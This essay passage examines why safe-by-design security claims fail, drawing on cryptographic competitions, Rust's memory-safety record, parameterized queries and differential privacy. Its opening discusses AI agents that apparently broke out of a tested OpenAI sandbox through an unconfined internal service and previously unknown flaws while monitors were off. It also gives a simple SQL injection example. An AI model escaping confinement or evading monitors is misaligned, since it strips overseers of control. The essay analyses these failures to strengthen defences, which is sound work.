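There is a good case that OpenAI simply confined its agents badly. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the agents' access to the internal service was "entirely unnecessary". The same article cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received a warning that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. OpenAI had also left its monitors off and failed to follow up on what its staff saw in May.

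Lampson's rules support this criticism. The July sandbox broke the transitivity rule, because the confined agents could call a service that OpenAI had not confined and should not have trusted. The message board was a storage channel, and Lampson thought an operating system could block such channels by fairly straightforward means once its designers had found them all. There is no sign in the published accounts that the agents needed an exotic covert channel. Running the agents on a machine with no network connection would have kept them away from Hugging Face.

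But a confined agent usually needs openings in its boundary to be useful. Agents that write software need to install other people's software, and agents that learn to search need access to material they can search. Each opening adds to the trusted base. Confined programs are also much better at finding flaws than the ones Lampson had in mind, and they keep improving, so a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain a newer one. OpenAI had tested the July sandbox, but its agents still found previously unknown flaws.

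The incidents count strongly against assuming that a company's sandbox is perfectly sealed, even when the company has tested it and has strong reasons to be careful. They don't refute the claim that a perfectly sealed system cannot act outside its boundary, which is close to true by definition. They are weaker evidence about other developers, or about how often sandboxes fail, because companies seldom announce that nothing escaped.

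They also do not test the original oracle proposal, because the July agents were running code and had instructions to exploit software, while an oracle would only answer questions. OpenAI plans to keep a model sealed only until it passes its review. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and the company's systems, so safety depends on the model's behaviour and on the monitors.

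## How often such arguments fail, and how much to discount them

The lack of reports about sandboxes that held is one example of selection bias, which affects the evidence on safe-by-design arguments of every kind. A collection that includes only failed arguments can't show how often such arguments fail. Ten failures would be half of the total if engineers had made 20 such arguments, but only one in a thousand if they had made 10,000.

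To find how often these arguments fail, someone has to write down every claim before anyone knows which will fail, and then wait for the results. Cryptography is one of the few fields where this happens, because standards bodies often choose new encryption methods by competition. Each team submits a design by a deadline, with a written argument that it is secure. The organiser publishes the full list, and other cryptographers, including rival teams, try to break the designs.

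### Proofs by reduction

The strongest of these arguments is usually a proof by reduction, which shows that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem. It does this with a procedure that would turn any method of breaking the scheme into a method of solving the problem. For example, Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that anyone who could decrypt messages in his scheme without the key could also find the prime factors of a very large number. The messages are therefore unreadable without the key as long as nobody can factor such numbers in a reasonable time.

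The weak point is the assumption that factoring is hard. Nobody has proved this for factoring or for any other problem behind today's public-key encryption. People believe it because many able mathematicians have looked for a fast method and not found one. In the terms used for the word counter, a reduction proves the exclusion premise, and the hardness of the problem is a stated assumption. If someone finds a fast method, the environment premise fails. This would be an unusual environment failure, because the assumption was false everywhere from the start and only people's knowledge changed.

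Reductions can also guarantee less than they seem to. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein gives several examples in the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026). One problem is looseness, which means that the proof's procedure for turning an attack into a solution of the underlying problem adds a lot of work. If an attack of t steps becomes a solution of 2⁴⁰ × t steps, and the problem needs 2¹²⁸ steps, the proof guarantees only that an attack needs at least 2⁸⁸ steps.

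Attackers can sometimes exploit this gap. Bernstein found that if people sent 2⁴⁰ messages (about a trillion) to one key in FrodoKEM, a scheme with a reputation for caution, an attacker could decrypt one of them with a large but feasible computation. FrodoKEM's designers replaced the vulnerable version.

Some reductions apply only to schemes much larger than the ones people use. ML-KEM, a new US standard for agreeing on secret keys, relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its supporters cite a theorem that, for large enough lattices, random examples of the underlying problem are as hard to solve as the worst ones. ML-KEM uses at most 1,024 dimensions, and Bernstein writes that the most careful proof of this kind, for the simpler FrodoKEM, needs far more than 10,000.

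A proof can also stay valid while its assumption becomes less credible. In 2012, Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for a lattice problem called ring-LWE. Their proof assumed that certain problems were hard on ideal lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. Attacks on ideal lattices have since improved so much that, in Bernstein's view, no expert would now rely on that assumption. Ring-LWE may still be hard, but the proof is no longer a good reason to think so.

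Bernstein was campaigning against a proposal to use ML-KEM without an older method alongside it, so he had a motive to stress the weaknesses. But other cryptographers can check these points.

### The fall of SIKE

A large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, so NIST, the US standards agency, has been running a competition to replace encryption that relies on factoring being hard. In July 2022 it advanced a scheme called SIKE to the fourth round. In SIKE, two people each take a secret walk between elliptic curves, mathematical objects already widely used in cryptography. Each publishes the curve where their walk ended, plus some extra information that the other person needs to compute the shared key. The designers assumed that nobody could reconstruct a walk from what was published.

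A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru released an attack that broke the version aimed at NIST's basic security level in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found a similar attack, and later work broke a larger version in 11 seconds. Castryck and Decru's attack relied on the extra information, so it did not solve the general problem of finding a path between two curves. It used a theorem from 1997, so the weakness could have been found at any time since SIKE was introduced.

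An early warning came in 2017, when Christophe Petit used the same extra information to attack some variants of SIDH, the protocol behind SIKE. Other researchers published improved versions of the attack in 2021. These attacks worked only on unbalanced variants, in which one person's secret walk is much longer than the other's, so they did not break SIKE itself. Other scrutiny had been reassuring. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) mentions a first-round comment that gave reasons to think SIKE's designers had underestimated how hard it was to attack.

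### The 69 designs of 2017

SIKE was one of 69 complete designs that NIST posted in 2017, and Bernstein's paper covers all of them up to November 2023. Bernstein counts a design as broken if a published attack on its smallest proposed version defeats the kind of security the designers promised and is easier than finding an AES-128 key by trial and error. AES-128 is a standard cipher with 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and NIST had set the difficulty of that search as the minimum. If it is unclear how hard an attack is, Bernstein counts the design as unbroken.

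| Group of designs | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complete submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Still unbroken when round one ended in January 2019 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Most of these designs failed by a wide margin. Bernstein recorded the difficulty of the attack as zero for 20 of the 33 broken designs, usually because someone had already carried it out. None of the attacks needed a quantum computer, although the competition was meant to find designs that could resist one.

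In the first year, researchers broke 21 of the 69 designs in round one, or 30 percent. That is close to an earlier estimate, based on the 15 designs submitted to the AES competition, that a design has about a one-in-three chance of being publicly broken within 12 months.

The 25 percent figure is more useful for judging claims that have already survived hostile testing. Experts had publicly attacked those 48 designs for about a year, and a quarter of them still failed in the next five years.

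NIST kept 10 of the 12 designs that researchers later broke, but only 18 of the 36 that they did not. Bernstein calculates that someone choosing 28 of the 48 at random would do this badly less than once in 100 tries. That calculation assumes the breaks were independent, but one paper broke four of the ten designs and another broke two, so the ten breaks came from only six lines of attack.

One possible explanation is that NIST preferred fast designs, and faster designs tend to be less secure. Another is that cryptographers spent more time attacking the designs NIST chose. In that case the rejected designs may be no safer, and the overall failure rate is higher than the table indicates.

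Bernstein repeatedly warns that the true rates could be much higher, because better attacks may yet break the designs that have survived so far. The paper also leaves out software faults. On the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein notes that most software libraries for Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, have needed repairs against a timing side-channel attack. On the other hand, the count covers only the smallest version of each original design, and some teams later repaired their designs.

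Bernstein had a stake in the results. He had co-designed several entries, including Classic McEliece and NTRU Prime, which he lists as unbroken, and had helped break four others. He was also in a legal dispute with NIST over access to its documents. But his count is easy to check, and NIST's list of designs broken in round one omitted only three of the 21 he counted. Leaving out those three would lower the first figure in the table to 43 percent and hardly change the others.

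Nobody has shown whether designs with a security proof fail less often than designs without one. Bernstein points out that supporters of such proofs rely on anecdotes, while a survey by critics lists many failures of "provably secure" schemes without counting the failures of other schemes. A comparison would also have to specify which proofs count, since anyone can prove that a scheme is as secure as itself.

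These rates do not carry over directly to other fields. The designs were new, the standard was strict, and many skilled people were trying to break them. Ordinary safety claims usually get less scrutiny from people trying to disprove them. That makes flaws less likely to be found, but there is no reason to think it reduces the number of flaws.

### Attacks found by AI in 2026

AI is now also used to find such weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an improved attack on HAWK, a candidate in a later NIST process for digital signatures. HAWK had been public since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack was developed and checked by the model Claude Mythos Preview in about 60 hours. It reduced the estimated number of basic operations needed to break a medium-sized version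 of HAWK from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸.

That is still impractical, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real data. But NIST estimates that finding an AES-128 key takes 2¹⁴³ operations, so this version no longer met the minimum Bernstein had used for the 2017 designs. HAWK's designers withdrew it within a day of the announcement.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many reductions. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be true. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ, for some constant c greater than zero. Lance Fortnow (2026), a complexity theorist, explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that a stronger version of the hypothesis was also refuted as a result.

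Many theorems have the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem has no fast solution". They remain valid, but because they share that assumption, they all stopped giving any reason to believe their conclusions at the same time. For example, the usual method for counting the edits that separate two strings of text takes time proportional to the product of their lengths. A 2015 theorem ruled out much faster methods if the stronger hypothesis was true. There may still be no such method, but the theorem is no longer evidence for that.

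The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) mentions that researchers have used the refutation to build somewhat faster attacks on structured lattices, which have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient.

The group, a panel of cryptographers, was mainly assessing a different result. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that on 30 November, Anthropic published several papers on lattices, produced with unreleased Claude models. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, the kind of lattice ML-KEM uses. A module lattice consists of k structured blocks of size n. For a fixed k, the algorithm's running time is n^O(log n), which grows much more slowly than an exponential.

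The new attack's advantage over older ones appears as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a related standard for signatures, keep n at 256 and gain security by increasing k. The Cryptography Incident Review Group found that, at the sizes people use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the older ones, which already need far more than anyone can carry out. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the smallest versions.

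*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it "remains confident" in its standards. The November attack therefore does not make Kyber a broken design by Bernstein's definition.

The November algorithm does weaken one reason for trusting Kyber, though. Kyber's designers chose lattices with more than one block partly because attacks on single-block lattices were improving. In June, Bernstein asked on the cr.yp.to blog whether such attacks would remain limited to single-block lattices. The November algorithm works on lattices with several blocks, at least for very large n, and the panel expects the attack to improve further.

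### What faster testing does to old confidence

Much of the confidence in a cryptographic scheme comes from the years of attack it has survived. If AI does more of the attacking, schemes will face more attack work per year than they used to, and past survival will be a poorer guide to whether a scheme will survive the next year.

Suppose a scheme has survived an amount of work T, and that we considered every failure rate equally likely before anyone attacked it. Its chance of surviving a further amount of work E is then T/(T + E). After ten years of human effort, its chance of surviving another year at the same pace is 10/11, or 91 percent. If AI does ten years' worth of work in that year, the chance is 10/20, or 50 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because the assumption about failure rates is arbitrary and AI may find different weaknesses than humans would with the same amount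 of work.

The same effect should let new confidence build faster. Anthropic found no improved attack on mainstream schemes that use unstructured lattices, and the panel considers this meaningful evidence that these schemes are secure. The panel also urges AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort the companies spent on each. Such reports would supply information that is normally missing because of selection bias.

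NIST and the US National Security Agency now want cryptographers to revise their projections to account for AI, and organisations to move faster to the new standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the measure of readiness has become agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly, rather than faith in any one algorithm.

### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

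*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) provides a way to take the possible flaws in a safety argument into account. It considers reports that give a catastrophe a tiny probability. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the report cannot fully account for the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. X can happen either with A true or with A false, and these cases don't overlap, so

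P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, each term on the right is the chance of the case multiplied by the chance of X in that case:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, we think the catastrophe unlikely, and give that a chance of one in a thousand too. Then

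P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A safe-by-design argument claims that the failure is impossible, so P(X|A) = 0 and only the second term remains. As an illustration, suppose that before hearing the word counter's developer, the law firm thought there was a 20 percent chance that the program would leak documents. The developer argues that a leak is impossible. If the firm gives the argument a 25 percent chance of being flawed, and would return to its original estimate if it were, the risk is

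P(X) = 0 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05.

The argument has cut the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent, a useful reduction that still leaves the risk far from zero. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a forum post, states that in general an argument we are 99 percent sure of can reduce a risk by at most a factor of 100, however extreme its conclusion.

The 25 percent here is made up, although it matches Bernstein's figure for designs that survived round one. Bernstein counted designs whose security failed, whereas P(not A) is the chance that the argument is flawed. A design can be secure even if the argument for it is wrong, so the share of flawed arguments among those designs was at least 25 percent and probably higher.

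Ord and colleagues argue that when the claimed risk is close to zero, nearly any other value is higher, so a flaw in the argument is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than claimed than that it is lower. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* puts this in terms of evidence. Only a strong argument justifies moving far from what we believed before, so if the argument is weak, we should move back toward that belief.

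The post also describes an exception. If a billion people each hold one lottery ticket, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and the possibility that we have misunderstood the lottery is no reason to raise that estimate. A misunderstanding is no more likely to favour Bob than anyone else, and one in a billion was already our starting estimate.

Another objection is that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy the world, and the risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should be kept, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, still a hundred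 times the report's figure.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues make P(A) easier to estimate by dividing an argument into its theory T, its model M and its calculations C. The argument is sound if all three are good enough for the purpose, so

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C),

assuming that mistakes in calculation are unrelated to the other two.

Their example of a bad theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He based it on the planet's heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces more of it. An example of a bad model is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. An example of a mistake in calculation is the Mars spacecraft NASA lost in 1999 because one program used imperial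 units where another expected metric.

Small chances of error add up in a long argument. One safety analysis for a particle collider in New York took about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of disaster was below two in a billion per year. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3 percent. That is more than a million times the risk the analysis calculated. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the reasoning. Their corrected estimate was lower still, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

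Dividing an argument into theory, model and calculation also helps locate the doubt about safe-by-design arguments. SIKE's argument failed in its theory, which held that nobody could solve the underlying problem. Spectre came from a model of the processor that left out timing. Fonseca and colleagues found a mistake in calculation in IronFleet, whose build tool treated a crashed prover as a success. Computer-checked proofs make mistakes in calculation much rarer, so as such proofs become common, a larger share of the remaining doubt will concern the theory and the model.

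### When a second argument helps

A second argument reduces the risk if it can still be sound when the first is flawed. Suppose the law firm hears two arguments that a leak is impossible, each with a 25 percent chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 percent. Multiplying that by the firm's original estimate of 20 percent lowers the risk of a leak to about 1.3 percent.

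Now suppose that both arguments assume an honest operating system, and that this assumption has a 20 percent chance of being false. Each argument also has its own 6.25 percent chance of another flaw, so its total chance of being flawed is still 25 percent. The chance that both are flawed is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.0625², or about 20.3 percent, which is only slightly lower than the 25 percent for one argument alone. Similarly, many results depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so one refutation affected them all.

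Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for offering several arguments, each covering cases where the previous one fails. Some people feared that the collider would create black holes that could swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first argued that such black holes would quickly decay. They then argued that any that did not decay would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger. In case that was wrong too, they used the observed ages of dense stars to argue that any black hole would grow too slowly to matter. All three arguments could still share a mistake about physics.

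Cryptographers can build the same kind of protection into a system by combining an older method with a newer one that relies on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. The Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages these hybrid schemes. Bernstein compares the older method to a seat belt, because it adds little overhead and limits the damage if the newer one fails. But the older method usually relies on elliptic curves, which an attacker with a large quantum computer could break.

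### Choosing what to compare an argument with

The formula requires a figure for P(not A), and people can get very different figures by choosing different comparisons. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. A company defending its safety argument can compare it to a published paper and claim a 0.1 percent chance of a flaw, while a critic can compare it to a new encryption scheme and claim 48 percent. In the dispute over tool AI, Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class of past cases that suits it and treats the matter as settled.

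The complaint is fair when someone chooses the reference class after seeing the answer. Bernstein reduced this risk by using a list NIST had fixed in 2017 and NIST's own selections. Someone judging a safety argument can similarly first decide which features matter, such as how new the design is and how long hostile experts have been testing it, and then look up how often similar designs failed.

A journal retracts a paper only if someone notices a serious flaw and the journal acts on it, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. The 0.1 percent figure is therefore too low even for papers. Bernstein's rates for these designs are also lower bounds, but safety arguments for mature products may fail less often than these designs did.

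If two classes still seem equally suitable, the higher rate has more effect on the estimate. The average of 0.1 percent and 25 percent is about 12.6 percent, which is about half the higher figure but more than 100 times the lower one. To justify a figure near 0.1 percent, a developer would have to show that the worse class does not apply. The developer would need to examine details of the argument, such as which assumptions it states, who has tried to break it, and whether anyone looked inside the spelling component.

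## Design claims that have held, and what they share

A developer who wants others to believe a flaw is unlikely needs to point to features that durable claims tend to have. Memory-safe programming languages, parameterized database queries and differential privacy are good examples to study because all three have been through many years of use and attack, though none has a perfect record.

### What a memory-safe language rules out

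Memory errors in C include writing past the end of an array and use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has released.

Java and Python avoid use-after-free by keeping memory until nothing refers to it, which takes extra work while the program runs. Rust does most of its checking before the program runs. Each value has one owner, and Rust frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but the compiler rejects the program if a reference could outlast the value. It also rejects the program if one part could change a value while another is still using a reference to it. The compiler often can't determine which position in a list a program will access, so Rust checks positions during the run and stops the program if one is out of range.

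Suppose a function makes a list of names, keeps a reference to the first name, deletes the list, and then prints the name. A C compiler will usually accept this, but the Rust compiler reports an error. The drawback, as *Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026) notes, is that Rust sometimes rejects safe programs too.

Some jobs, such as controlling hardware, need operations that the Rust compiler cannot check. A programmer can permit them by marking a block of code "unsafe", but must then make sure the block is correct. Rust's full claim is therefore that a program has no memory errors if its unsafe code, the standard library and the compiler are all correct.

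### Android's record

Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019. The earlier figures below come from Google (2022) and Google (2024), and the latest come from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
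| 2025 | not given | below 20% |

Memory errors now make up a far smaller share of Android's vulnerabilities than the industry's usual 70 percent. Android's total stayed at around 20 vulnerabilities a month up to 2022, so other kinds of flaw made up more of that total, but they were generally less severe. In 2022, memory errors were 36 percent of Android's vulnerabilities and 86 percent of the critical ones.

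In 2022 Google cautioned that correlation doesn't necessarily mean causation. Over the same years, it had also improved its tools for finding and containing errors in C and C++. But other projects had adopted those tools without seeing a similar change, so the new languages are the likelier cause.

The speed of the decline is surprising because Google left most of the old C and C++ in place. Google explained in 2024 that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. If flaws last λ years on average before someone finds and fixes them, a fraction e^(−t/λ) remains after t years. With λ = 2.5, five-year-old code keeps e⁻², or about 14 percent, of its original flaws, so its flaw density is 7.4 times lower than that of new code.

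That calculation covers only flaws that somebody eventually finds. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that AI bug hunters are now searching the kernel's 40 million lines, and that its maintainers are "completely overwhelmed". Old C code may contain more flaws than people assumed when few were being reported.

Vander Stoep also compared Rust directly with C and C++. Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust had one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for its C and C++ code was about 1,000 per million lines.

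The gap between Rust and C and C++ is too wide to be chance, even though a single flaw gives only a rough estimate of Rust's rate. If the true rate for Rust were 1.1 flaws per million lines, we would expect about 5.5 flaws in 5 million lines, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 2.7 percent. Even that rate would be about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. A stronger objection is that the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws.

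### Where Rust's guarantee gave way

Android's single case was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images. The error was in unsafe code, which makes up about 4 percent of Android's Rust. Google fixed it before any public release, and Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would have kept attackers from exploiting it.

A month after Vander Stoep's post, the Linux kernel's developers disclosed a flaw in the Rust version of Binder, the component that passes messages between Android programs. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Rust Code Sees Its First CVE Vulnerability* identifies it as the first publicly numbered vulnerability in the kernel's Rust code. *CVE-2025-68260* (2025), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, quotes a comment that the programmer had written above an unsafe operation, stating that an item was always either in one particular list or in no list. Another function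 briefly moved items to a temporary list, so two threads could change the same item at once and corrupt memory. The environment premise failed because the programmer's stated assumption was false, but since it was written down, whoever investigated the crash could see what to check.

Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, writes that the vast majority of memory errors in Rust require the `unsafe` keyword. But programmers who never write it still depend on other people's unsafe code. In November, Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, described several flaws that Microsoft's FORGE Lab had found with an AI system. Some let a program written entirely in safe Rust misuse memory. The library's developers had wrongly assumed that certain code would not stop partway through, that user-supplied code was correct, or that the underlying system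 would behave as expected.

The Rust compiler also has flaws. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes a bug, filed in October, that lets safe code read freed memory. The Rust project replied that only deliberately malicious code would exploit it. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December Anthropic asked its model Claude to prove that safe Rust is safe, and Claude produced dozens of counterexamples.

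How much these holes matter depends on who writes the program. Google uses Rust to guard against its own engineers' mistakes, and they are unlikely to write such strange code by accident. Relying on the compiler to confine a stranger's program would be dangerous, because the stranger could write such code on purpose. The same Anthropic work found more than 100 flaws in a Linux verifier that is meant to confine small, untrusted programs by checking them before the kernel runs them.

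Memory safety also fails to prevent many kinds of vulnerability. corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* reviews 44 vulnerabilities that Canonical disclosed in April 2026 in a Rust rewrite of coreutils, the basic command-line tools of Linux. None was a memory error. In one, the command `kill -1`, which the original tool treats as an incomplete request, sent a stop signal to every process the user could see. The original C tools had several memory errors in the same period, so the rewrite did avoid the errors Rust is meant to prevent. But anyone who took "written in Rust" to mean "secure" was relying on a false coverage premise.

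Some critics call Rust unsafe because programmers can bypass its checks. One is the developer of Fil-C, a compiler Sarnacki mentions that makes existing C and C++ programs stop at an invalid memory access. The critics are right that Rust's guarantee is conditional, but the Android figures show that the conditions have rarely failed in practice so far.

### Queries that keep instructions and data apart

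A library's website lets readers search by author. Its program builds a query by joining pieces of text:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = '` + name + `'`

This works for Le Guin. For O'Brien, the database receives `author = 'O'Brien'`, treats the apostrophe in the name as the end of the text, and tries to read `Brien'` as part of the instructions. The reader gets an error message. In an attack called SQL injection, someone deliberately types text that the database can run as a command.

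With a parameterized query, the program sends the instructions with a placeholder:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`

With a parameterized query, a program sends the database the query first and the author's name separately. The database works out the query's structure before it receives the name, then compares the name with the authors in its table. No name can change the structure, because the database never treats the name as instructions. Programmers therefore don't need to list dangerous characters and risk missing one. Safetensors provides similar protection for model files by having no field that could specify a function to run.

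Parameterized queries protect only the values that a program sends as parameters. A placeholder can usually stand for a value but not for a column name, so a programmer who lets users choose how to sort results may go back to building the query by joining text. Choosing from a fixed list of columns avoids this problem. A parameterized query can also call a procedure inside the database that builds another query by joining text. In both cases the structure premise fails, because the dangerous query isn't really parameterized.

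SQL injection persists mainly because building queries by joining text is easy and appears to work. A programmer who tests a search with ordinary names will see correct results, and neither the language nor the database will report an error. An organisation can prevent this by giving its programmers only tools that reject queries built this way. Google calls this kind of approach Safe Coding, and reported in 2024 that it had been remarkably successful against cross-site scripting, a similar error in which a web page treats a user's text as code.

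### Differential privacy

Suppose a health office publishes the number of people in a village who have a disease, without naming them. The count is 41. Anna moves away, and the next count is 40. Anyone who knows that nothing else changed now knows that Anna has the disease.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding randomness to the answer. The promise is that including or leaving out any one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, gives the standard definition. A randomized function f is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs and every pair of databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record,

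Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[f(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means more privacy. For a count, the usual method adds noise y from a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−ε|y|). One person changes the count by at most 1, so the noise needed to reach a given output also changes by at most 1. The density of that noise therefore changes by at most a factor of e^ε.

The guarantee doesn't depend on what an attacker already knows. By Bayes' rule, after seeing an output O, the attacker's odds between the two databases are

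p(D|O) / p(D′|O) = (Pr[O|D] / Pr[O|D′]) × (p(D) / p(D′)).

The last term contains everything the attacker knew beforehand, including every other villager's diagnosis. The office controls only the term before it, which is at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who thought there was a 50 percent chance that Anna was in the count can raise that estimate to at most 52.5 percent.

Each further answer weakens this protection. Twenty answers at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of up to 2, which could raise the attacker's confidence from 50 to 88 percent. The guarantee also doesn't stop people from inferring things about Anna from general facts. If the data show that smokers often get the disease, and Anna smokes, a stranger can infer that she is at higher risk whether or not she took part.

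The theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited precision. This matters because gaps in the possible noise values can reveal the true answer. If the noise were always an even number, for example, an even output would mean the true count was even, however large the noise, so anyone choosing between 40 and 41 would know which was right. Mironov found a subtler version of this problem in actual software. Rounding left gaps in the noise a computer could produce, and the gaps fell in different places for different true answers. Some outputs were therefore possible with one database and impossible with its neighbour, which violates the definition.

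All four publicly available general-purpose systems had this flaw, although the designers of some had taken care to block timing leaks. The structure premise was false, as it was for the certified neural networks, because the program differed slightly from the function in the theorem. Mironov proposed a modified method and proved it private under mild assumptions about the computer's arithmetic.

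Even after that, *Are We There Yet?* (2021) presented further attacks through floating-point arithmetic, as well as attacks through timing. It lists the US Census Bureau, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that use differential privacy. Tumult, which sells differential privacy software, describes in *Tiny bits matter* how it searched its own code and similar projects for precision errors. The mathematical claim has held throughout, so a user has more reason to doubt the program than the mathematics.

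### Marks of a durable claim

Seven features seem to help a claim last. Each has a case that supports it and a case that strains it.

| Mark | Case that supports it | Case that strains it |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow, exactly stated property | Differential privacy's formula let Mironov identify outputs that broke the promise | The Rust coreutils had no known memory errors but 44 other vulnerabilities |
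| A written list of assumptions | seL4's list covered the causes of the 2026 flaws in verified configurations | Binder's programmer wrote the assumption down, and it was false |
| A small trusted base | Safetensors needs only a simple file reader | Rust relies on a compiler and about 34,000 library functions, and still does well |
| Enforcement that doesn't depend on the part under suspicion | A database keeps a parameter out of the instructions whatever the user types | OpenAI's July sandbox was separate from the agents, and they got out |
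| No strong incentive to remove the constraint | Android's Rust changes spend less time in review than its C++ changes | Chrome kept site isolation despite using 10 to 13 percent more memory |
| Long hostile testing | Researchers spent eight months on three verified systems and found no protocol bugs | A hole in Rust's compiler lasted 11 years |
| Failures that show | Scudo turns a silent overflow into a crash | Privacy leaks through rounding are invisible, yet the definition has lasted |

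The marks are worth taking seriously because each makes a particular premise easier to check or harder to break. The table doesn't show that a claim with more marks is proportionally safer. The outcomes of these cases were already known, and someone choosing other cases might produce a different list of marks.

When a claim states an exact property, readers can more easily see what it doesn't cover. A law firm that reads "no text leaves over a network" is more likely to ask about stolen laptops than one that reads "secure". Writing down assumptions helps with the environment premise, as long as someone checks them. Sun's unstated assumption about deserialization went unchecked for years.

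A small trusted base leaves fewer places for the structure premise to fail. A large one can be tolerable when its faults are hard to trigger by accident, as in Rust, but OpenAI's agents were actively looking for faults. The more capable and hostile the thing behind the barrier, the more a small trusted base matters. Independent enforcement matters for the same reason. A language model's refusal to recite a book is not independently enforced, because the refusal comes from the model itself.

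Incentives are the easiest shared feature to overlook because they don't affect whether the argument is correct. Tool AI lost its main constraint because agents were more useful. Rust, by contrast, gives an engineer on a deadline little reason to go back to C++. Vander Stoep reports that Android's Rust changes spend about 25 percent less time in code review than C++ changes, and that Google reverses medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

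Testing by hostile experts is the most direct check on the exclusion premise, because they can find assumptions that nobody stated. The results are more informative when failures are easy to see. Ten years without a reported crash is some evidence that a program doesn't crash, but a privacy leak could go unreported for that long because nobody looked at the last digits of the output.

### The case for layers

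Jeremiah Grossman, a security specialist writing for the company Root Evidence, says in *AI Security will be Bolted On* (2026) that arguments of this kind claim too much, because designers cannot defend against attack techniques that nobody has discovered. SQL injection, buffer overflows and many other attacks were discovered only after the vulnerable technology was widely used. He thinks defenders should watch how attackers behave, adapt quickly, and accept that they will always add some security afterwards.

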